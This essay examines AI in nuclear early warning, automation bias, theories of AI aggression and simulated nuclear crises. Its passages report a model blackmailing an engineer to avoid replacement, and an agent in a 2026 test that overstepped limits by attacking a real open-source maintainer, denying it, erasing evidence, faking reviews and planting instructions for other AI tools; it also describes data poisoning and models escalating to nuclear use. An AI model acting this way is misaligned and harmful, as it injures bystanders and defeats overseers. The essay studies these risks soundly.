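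The political scientist Nathan Orlando argued in the journal *Survival* in 2026 that even a slight departure from standard procedure can paralyse or deceive an AI system, according to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. His examples were CAPTCHA tests and GPT-4, but newer models cope with unfamiliar problems far better than GPT-4 did. A very capable system might have worked out that the moon was in the radar's path. But it would have had only minutes and no past cases to check its answer against, and so would the officers receiving that answer.

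### Can better fusion remove false alarms?

There is a good case that AI would make warning safer. Agahi describes software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which might have helped Petrov's centre. He also describes software that looks for unusual sensor readings to find faulty equipment, which might have found a fault like the one in June 1980. Most of the benefit in peacetime would come from removing false alarms. In the example above, cutting false alarms by 90% raises the chance that a peacetime alarm is real from 2.7% to 21%, while perfect detection alone would leave it at 2.7%.

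Combining data from several sensors could help even more. Suppose the satellites report an attack during the crisis in the example. If a radar that would detect 99.9% of attacks shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 99% to about 9%. Software that made this comparison quickly could also give a president more time to decide. In Blair's timeline of a US launch decision, ten minutes pass before deliberation begins. If the software saved three of them, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven.

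The benefit of using different kinds of sensors depends on their failing independently. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, can mislead an infrared satellite but not a radar. But if one program processes the data from both, an error in that program can affect everything the president sees. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught errors in NORAD's processed information by comparing it with data that came directly from the sensors. An AI system that replaced the separate displays with a single assessment could remove that check.

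Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, gave a similar warning in *Arms Control Today* in 2025. He wrote that using AI to build one picture from many sources "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on for nuclear decisions. Kimball (2026) quoted him in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates. A combined picture can look complete even when half of its sources are missing or out of date, and a map or written summary may not show how uncertain each part is.

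The opacity of AI systems makes such a picture harder to question. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they cannot be certain that it is correct. Petrov could explain why a report of five missiles seemed wrong, and his superiors could have disputed his reason. A machine-learning system may give only a classification and a confidence score. A language model can add an explanation, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

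Designers could avoid part of this problem by showing the data from each sensor next to the combined assessment. Similarly, after June 1980, SAC required its duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's information with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. Most of the other repairs were also simple. NORAD changed the message format so that a line check no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a screen that showed what it was sending to the other command posts. It also moved software testing to a separate site to keep test data out of the live system, according to the Government Accountability Office's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. None of these repairs required machine learning, so past false alarms only partly support the case for AI.

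### Corrupted data and deception

The Thule and 1980 errors had natural or accidental causes, but an adversary could also try to cause an error deliberately. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples from which a system learns. For instance, the attacker might add recordings of missile launches that have an unusual flicker and are labeled "not a missile". The trained system would work normally in tests that did not include the flicker, and the attacker could later use the flicker to hide a real launch. Kimball lists such manipulation among the risks of using AI in nuclear operations.

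An attacker can also deceive the finished system without touching its training data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* describes a hacker who makes the US or Russian warning system show an attack that isn't happening, so that a leader retaliates before anyone can check. A third party might do this to make two rivals fight, though an enemy state would have little reason to provoke a nuclear strike on itself. A state planning a first strike would instead want to make real missiles look harmless, or to cause so many false alarms that operators stop trusting the system.

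These attacks are possible, but none is known to have happened. An attacker would need access to closely guarded networks or training data, or would have to work out from outside what the system looks for. Separate sensors would make the attack harder, since the attacker would have to deceive all of them consistently. But the 1979 alarm is evidence that a detailed false attack can appear on the real displays, even by accident.

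### Automation bias

All these errors are more dangerous if the people who check the system trust it too much. Officers who always defer to the software will not correct a false warning, even when other information contradicts it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to such advice in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the experimenters described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random,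 and participants could keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on people's knowledge of AI and experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who did well during practice were also less likely to switch.

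Switching answers is not always a sign of automation bias, because good advice should sometimes change a person's mind. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on little data, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The participants were ordinary adults identifying aircraft in an online survey, so the results may not apply to warning crews with years of training. The clearest result is that a little experience with AI may make people rely on it more, which matters for a military that is giving chatbots to millions of staff.

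In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to be US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested, and switched almost twice as often when it had.

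This is encouraging evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, but it doesn't establish that the training caused the difference. The cadets did much better than the public sample in the practice rounds, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to respond to a real event, such as a nuclear attack, because the machine gave no alert.

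Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice and so seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. But the problem is real. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of their combat system, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, had correctly identified it as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

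How far people trust a machine also depends on its record. Wainstein reports that in a 1958 test of the radar line across the Arctic, one alarm system sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and operators lost confidence in it. Another gave about 9,750 alarms, of which only 14% were genuine. Very reliable automation has the opposite effect. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An AI warning system that had been right for years could therefore be hardest to doubt when it made its first serious mistake. Crews could practise with deliberately false warnings, but an exercise cannot fully reproduce the pressure of a real alarm.

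### Less time to correct a mistake

Most of the corrections in the historical cases took a few minutes, and sometimes decision-makers have little more time than that. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had in fact detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

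AI can lengthen or shorten this time. Faster analysis gives a leader more minutes to think if nothing else changes. But commanders may use the saved time to consider more options or to respond sooner, and an adversary with similar software may speed up its own preparations. Orlando estimates that missiles that are faster or harder to detect could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. Under that pressure, a government might come to depend on AI just to keep up, and skip checks it would have made in a slower crisis.

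Early precautions can also cause new alarms on the other side. In June 1980, a US airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was already under way. When journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might detect such an alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could not assure them that this would not happen. If software on both sides detected and answered alerts within seconds, the two sides could exchange several rounds of alerts before anyone found the original error.

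The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces could start the same process during a conventional war. Suppose a state relies on one satellite network to detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and its opponent disables part of the network to protect a conventional attack. The first state's AI system has learned that an enemy would blind the warning satellites before a nuclear strike, so it raises its estimate of the chance of one. That estimate may be reasonable given the data, but the opponent was not planning a nuclear strike. Kimball warns that a state could misinterpret a cyberattack on a shared command network in the same way, and that badly configured software meant for conventional forces could contribute to accidental nuclear use.

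Such an attack would affect every part of the earlier calculation. War would make a nuclear attack more likely, damaged equipment would produce more false alarms, and losing a satellite or radar could deprive officers of the independent sensor they need to recognise those alarms. AI could help by working out which sensors still function and how reliable their data are. But its developers would have even less relevant training data, because no nuclear-armed state has lost part of its warning network in a war with another.

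## Would a superintelligent AI be aggressive in the way people are?

A false warning can start a war even if none of the machines involved has aims of its own. An AI system with a reason to harm people would pose a different danger, because it could try another method each time someone stopped it. Whether a superintelligent system would have such a reason depends partly on where human aggression comes from. If aggression comes with intelligence, more intelligent systems should be more aggressive. If it is a product of evolution, a system that never evolved might lack it, unless training produces it or it serves the system's goals.

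### Five motives for aggression

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Others usually add revenge and loyalty to a group. Each motive has a plausible evolutionary explanation, though biologists still argue about the details.

The simplest evolutionary reason for aggression is gain, and animals can fight for gain without anger. Those that fought for food, territory or mates when the likely benefit exceeded the risk of injury left more offspring. Chimpanzees, for instance, mostly kill members of neighbouring groups when the attackers greatly outnumber their victims.

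Two rivals who would both prefer peace can still fight if each suspects the other of preparing an attack, because striking first may seem safer. Evolution probably favoured being somewhat too suspicious, because wrongly trusting a rival even once could be fatal.

Status brought our ancestors allies, food and mates, and people came to want it for its own sake. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that this explains why many killings between men start with an insult or some other apparently trivial dispute, in which the men are defending their reputations.

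Revenge is harder to explain, since it takes effort and risk and does not undo the original injury. The usual explanation is that it deters attacks. People avoid attacking someone known to retaliate, and anger makes the threat believable because an angry person will retaliate even when it leaves them worse off. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem, since retaliation would not bring back a destroyed city. The Soviet Dead Hand system was a way to make retaliation credible without relying on anyone's anger.

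Loyalty leads people to risk their lives for a group and to treat harming outsiders as a duty. It also spreads conflicts to people who had no part in the original quarrel. Loyalty may have evolved because groups whose members fought for one another displaced groups whose members did not, or because loyal individuals received more help from their neighbours.

Training selects for traits in an AI system, as evolution did in people, even though the system has no offspring to feed and no ancestors who survived raids. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Both stages strengthen whatever internal patterns raise the score, so a motive could appear because it is common in human text or because it helps the system succeed.

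| Motive | How it could arise in a trained system | What behaviour would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Almost any goal that requires money, computers or access | Harm that stops when it fails or an easier route appears |
| Fear of being struck first | A goal that the system could not reach if people shut it down | Attacks on people who could shut it down, and fewer of them after credible assurances |
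| Status | Imitation of people, or rewards for beating rivals | Costly efforts to outrank others when rank has no use |
| Revenge | Imitation, or training in which retaliation deters opponents | Harm to past opponents after it has stopped being useful |
| Group loyalty | Imitation, or an assignment to serve one state | Favouring its own side beyond what the task requires |

Having any goal could be enough to make an AI aggressive for gain or out of fear. The other three motives would have to come from something more specific in its training.

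### The case that evolution, not intelligence, produced the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it does not determine the end. Humans have both intelligence and a will to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He noted that the two don't always go together even in people, since women are as intelligent as men but much less given to conquest.

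Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. LeCun has also cited orangutans, which are about as intelligent as chimpanzees but live mostly alone and care much less about rank. On this view, an AI system would seek dominance only if someone built that desire into it, and engineers have no reason to do so.

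Pinker also addressed the worry that AI could cause harm by taking an instruction too literally. He wrote that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Some writers go further and expect a superintelligence to adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent minds converge on the same morality, and that a system could recognise moral truths without acting on them.

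Some evidence suggests that AI misconduct depends more on training than on intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the variation to how developers had trained each model. This supports LeCun and Zador on the narrow point that being smarter does not by itself make a system behave worse. But every model tried to cheat some of the time, though presumably no developer wanted it to. None of the models was superintelligent, so the finding may not hold for more capable systems.

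The claim that nobody has a reason to build a desire for power into AI is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and the most powerful systems may well come from states that want more influence abroad. States that don't put power first would tend to lose ground to those that do. This competition could favour power-seeking AI much as natural selection favoured power-seeking apes, even though machines don't reproduce.

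### The case that power is useful for almost any goal

A second group of writers agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not by itself give a system goals, but still expects dangerous behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to take over other machines. It would do these things without hostility, and without anyone having given it a desire for survival or power.

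The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Pursuing these goals could harm people as a side effect. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill even though nobody involved hates ants. They add that the argument does not depend on consciousness, since a system can plan strategically whether or not it experiences anything.

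Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger extended the argument to weapons in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2019). They argued that an AI growing more powerful would expect resistance from governments and rival AI systems, so it would have a reason to acquire military power, either to defeat them or to bargain from strength. The possible results they listed included blackmail and nuclear strikes on rivals. They thought that even a benevolent AI might arm itself for the same reason.

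An AI with no evolutionary history could still fear being struck first. People who suspect that an AI is about to escape their control have a reason to shut it down, and an AI that predicts this has a reason to act before they do. Rendall and colleagues note that both sides might then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, imagined the same problem between two machines. In his fictional scenario, an American system takes control of all US defences, and within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart rates the threat at nearly 100% and attacks. Both machines are trying to protect something and do not act out of anger.

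The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that power would help a system to the claim that the system will seize power. An AI asked to finish a report by five o'clock would gain little from an arsenal. A system with larger ambitions might find trade or persuasion easier than force, and its goals could include respect for limits that people set. Power-seeking is most likely in a system that has long-term goals that are hard to satisfy and estimates that it has a good chance of success. In 2023 the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking, meaning power-seeking by systems that pursue something other than what their developers or users intended. She concluded that one could not be very confident that it was a large existential risk, or that it posed no such risk.

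An early test seemed to support the prediction about self-preservation. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails indicating that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible had a secret. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs. But the test was artificial. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing alternatives. For example, if the model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line to its instructions to make the executive unreachable.

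The 84% figure also fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the model resorted to blackmail even when it read in the emails that its replacement would have similar values. A system that pursued only its goals would have had much less reason to resist a successor that shared them. Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation, since language models train on many stories of people and fictional machines fighting to stay alive.

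### The case that AI would inherit human conduct

People evolved a tendency towards revenge and rivalry and have written about it for thousands of years. Developers trained language models on that writing, so a system could learn the same behaviour without sharing human biology. If this kind of imitation matters, Pinker's contrast between evolved humans and designed machines is too simple.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, made a military version of this argument in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). According to Rendall and colleagues, he warned that AI trained on human data would build the biases of states and designers into weapon systems. For example, a model trained on one country's military writing might classify an opponent's exercises as threatening and its own side's as routine, showing something like group loyalty even though nobody had asked for it.

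Rewards for winning could have a similar effect. In a game that two players repeat many times, a player that always punishes betrayal often does better than one that forgives everything. A system trained on such games could learn to retaliate out of habit, and might keep doing so in a war where retaliation no longer deterred anyone. A government might even want an AI that was certain to retaliate against a nuclear attack, as a more intelligent version of a "dead hand" system, which is designed to strike back even if the country's leaders have been killed.

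Rendall and colleagues cite the argument of Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy, that AI relies on recognising patterns and is poorly suited to tasks that require empathy or a grasp of context. He suggested that an AI that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. So a trained system could pick up human suspicion from its training text without the empathy that sometimes restrains it. Alternatively, it could be less prone than people to the emotions that distort their judgement. Some of the scholars whom Rendall and colleagues cite consider this a reason to expect fewer wars from miscalculation.

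Language models can imitate vengeful or proud leaders, and have escalated in some simulated nuclear crises. It is harder to establish whether vengeance or pride would guide a model that nobody has asked to play a leader.

### The attack on a software project in July 2026

The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated company network and retrieve protected data. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, accounted for 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

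Most of those actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the totals overstate the number of separate events. Comparing the models by run is fairer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, though the two models may not have faced identical conditions.

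In the worst case, the agent was searching online for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent found a second developer because the name of a public software project happened to match a word from the exercise's theme. Neither developer had anything to do with the test. The agent planned to hide malicious code in the software one of them maintained and take control of a machine inside the simulated network once an automatic update installed the code there, but no such update would have come.

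It kept at this for 34 hours. It offered the maintainer a real bug fix with malicious code inside, timed for when the maintainer was likely to be online. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the project history to remove the evidence. It then used a second fake account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second. It also hid instructions on the site for other people's AI coding tools to follow. The maintainer refused the code, and investigators have found no resulting harm.

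The test conditions made this more likely. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed agents towards forbidden ones. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

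### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person or that the agent was on the real internet. They then had the model continue in a simulation, 25 times at each level of clarification.

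With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. The researchers also interrupted the task to ask the model about the attack. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person, but the attacks did not become less frequent. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

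Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by concluding, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to a question about the maintainer, it cited a file in the project for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such tools. In 12% it cited the year, 2026, which was correct. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that no real person was involved. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects how a reasoner reads the evidence. They suspect that training had favoured models that accept whatever belief lets them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

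Other models behaved similarly, though less often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for four others.

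The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved better on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. All the scenarios were also cybersecurity exercises, which are designed to reward intrusion.

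### Why this was not hatred

By the tests in the table above, the agent's behavior fits the pattern of gain. It chose its target through a chance keyword match, and the maintainer had done nothing to provoke it. It attacked because it had wrongly calculated that the project offered a way into the simulated network. When Mythos 5 gave up in the later scenarios, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account.

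Its excuses also fit this explanation, because an agent that wanted to hurt someone would not need to conclude that the victim was imaginary. Most of the attacking models also did not dwell on the harm. Across the replays, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour, but the choice of target supports the same explanation and does not depend on that reasoning.

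An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. They were all working on the same task, so cooperation was useful to each of them, which is enough to explain the behavior even though it looks a little like group loyalty.

Pinker, LeCun and Zador can fairly point out that nothing in the incident suggests a drive to dominate. But the incident weakens Pinker's argument that a clever system would understand what people meant, because it showed that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. Mythos 5 could correctly state that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still carried out the attack.

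The incident supports Omohundro and Bostrom's main point that a system can harm people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. It gives much less support to the stronger prediction that such systems will seek power in general. The agent sought access to one machine for one task, and no agent in the test tried to break out of the secure environment or attack the institute's own systems. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which a Claude model reached the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise, after being told in its instructions that it had no connection. In those incidents too, the model was working on an assigned task.

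Imitation may also explain part of the incident. The false reviewer and the public thank-you are familiar tricks of human fraud, which the model presumably learned from human text. But the incident is evidence only that the model copied people's methods, not that it copied their motives.

### What difference the motive makes

Suppose a potential attacker has a chance *p* of success, would gain *G* from succeeding, expects to lose *C* by attacking, and could get *A* peacefully. If it cares only about the gain, it attacks when *pG* − *C* is greater than *A*. Defenders can then stop it by making success less likely, increasing the attacker's losses, or offering a better alternative.

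A vengeful attacker also values the harm itself, by an amount *R*, and attacks when *pG* + *R* − *C* is greater than *A*. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance (*p*) of gaining 100 (*G*) and brings losses of 20 (*C*) either way, while the peaceful alternative (*A*) is worth nothing. An attacker that cares only about gain expects to lose 10, so it stays at peace. If revenge is worth 30, the attacker expects to come out 20 ahead. Even if better defences reduce its chance of gaining anything to zero, it still expects to come out 10 ahead as long as it can hurt its opponent. Revenge therefore makes a negotiated settlement harder to reach. So does a desire for status, which may be equally hard to satisfy because an offer that benefits both sides does not raise the attacker's rank above its opponent's.

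An instrumental aggressor is therefore easier to deter in principle, but only by threatening something it values. The threat of losing a city deters a government because the government values the city. An AI might value only its task. Shutting it down would then be the strongest threat, but also the one most likely to give it a reason to strike first. The AI may also misjudge its chances of success. The Mythos 5 agent persisted for 34 hours with an attack that could never have achieved its aim, because its plan rested on a false belief that suited the task.

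Human aggressors also have restraints that an instrumental aggressor may lack. People tire, feel pity, fear death and sometimes forgive, and revenge can end once the avenger feels that the wrong has been repaid. A system that treated people purely as obstacles would have no wish to make them suffer, but it would also have no reason of its own to spare them if killing them were the easiest way to remove them permanently.

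## What have AI models done in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers have tested language models in invented nuclear crises by asking them to lead or advise a state. The results vary widely, even for a single model. Three 2026 studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the first, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. In the second, it reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games. In the third, it launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs in every situation and language. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from what the researchers asked it to do.

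### The first experiments

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. One model played all eight countries in a crisis that lasted 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and goals, and chose every day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A model then described the consequences. Some games started peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

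All five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their decisions. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, but later models have been just as sensitive to the scenario.

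### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

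Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose simultaneously, so each had to anticipate the other.

The models chose from an escalation ladder, a ranking of crisis actions from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Payne's version had 30 steps. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and the other 21 rose through sanctions, conventional war, nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each step but not its numerical value.

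Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a state chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for military targets near the battlefield, and strategic ones are for the enemy's homeland and cities. Each model played 14 games, counting its game against itself twice, so 7% is a single game.

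| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The column for tactical use may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it also includes every higher step. Two of those steps are threats to destroy cities, which a state could make before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Claude once chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

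The study's best-known figure, 95%, refers to two results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reported that in 95% of games both sides sent nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and that in 95% at least one side reached the level of tactical use. The second figure represents 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signalling. Neither figure is the share of decisions in which the models chose nuclear weapons.

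All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game, after being told in its briefing that the opponent was about to launch. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident in the simulation raised it to the maximum. One of those accidents turned several tactical strikes, which GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited to military targets", into an attack on the enemy's cities. Claude often threatened an all-out nuclear attack but never carried one out.

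Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, did little to restrain the models. They treated all-out war as a limit to stay below, but the first use of a nuclear weapon fell far short of that limit.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four matches against the other models. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight matches.

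In one contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won with a limited nuclear strike. Its opponents rarely expected such a move, because they had concluded from its earlier restraint that it would hold back again. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false warnings might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Claude, which had won all six of its open-ended matches, lost four of its six matches with deadlines.

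The deadlines may not fully explain the results, because they came with different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. But he reports that GPT-5.2 had held back in the expected-attack scenario when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that the time limit itself mattered. If so, a model that passes a safety test when it has plenty of time could still be dangerous in the last minutes of a missile warning.

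### Rules that rewarded escalation

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture. The mildest action they took was to return to their original positions, which they did 45 times (about 7% of their choices). In *Shall we play a game?*, a plain-language account of the research, Payne (2026) called the lack of concessions perhaps the study's most alarming result.

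The rules made this result much less surprising. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore brought a state closer to defeat. Threats against cities gained their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a further reason to use one. Nuclear strikes weakened the armed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. The two sides also could not end the game with a settlement.

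The briefings also encouraged escalation. Several warned the leaders that backing down would make their allies desert them or encourage challengers around the world. In the scenario in which Gemini launched its all-out attack, the briefing included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini was following the logic of its instructions, but its choice was still a bad sign, since Claude treated the same scenario with suspicion and pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence provided.

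The rules can't explain why the models differed. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini played each other and escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, although one of them was slowly losing territory. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate until defeat was certain, but he could not check this without access to the training.

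The games also gave little evidence that nuclear threats keep the peace. After one model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time, partly because the models often misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake. But at the middle levels of the ladder, which run from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

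### Advice to real states

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play against each other. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict. In those 76, the model advised a named nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

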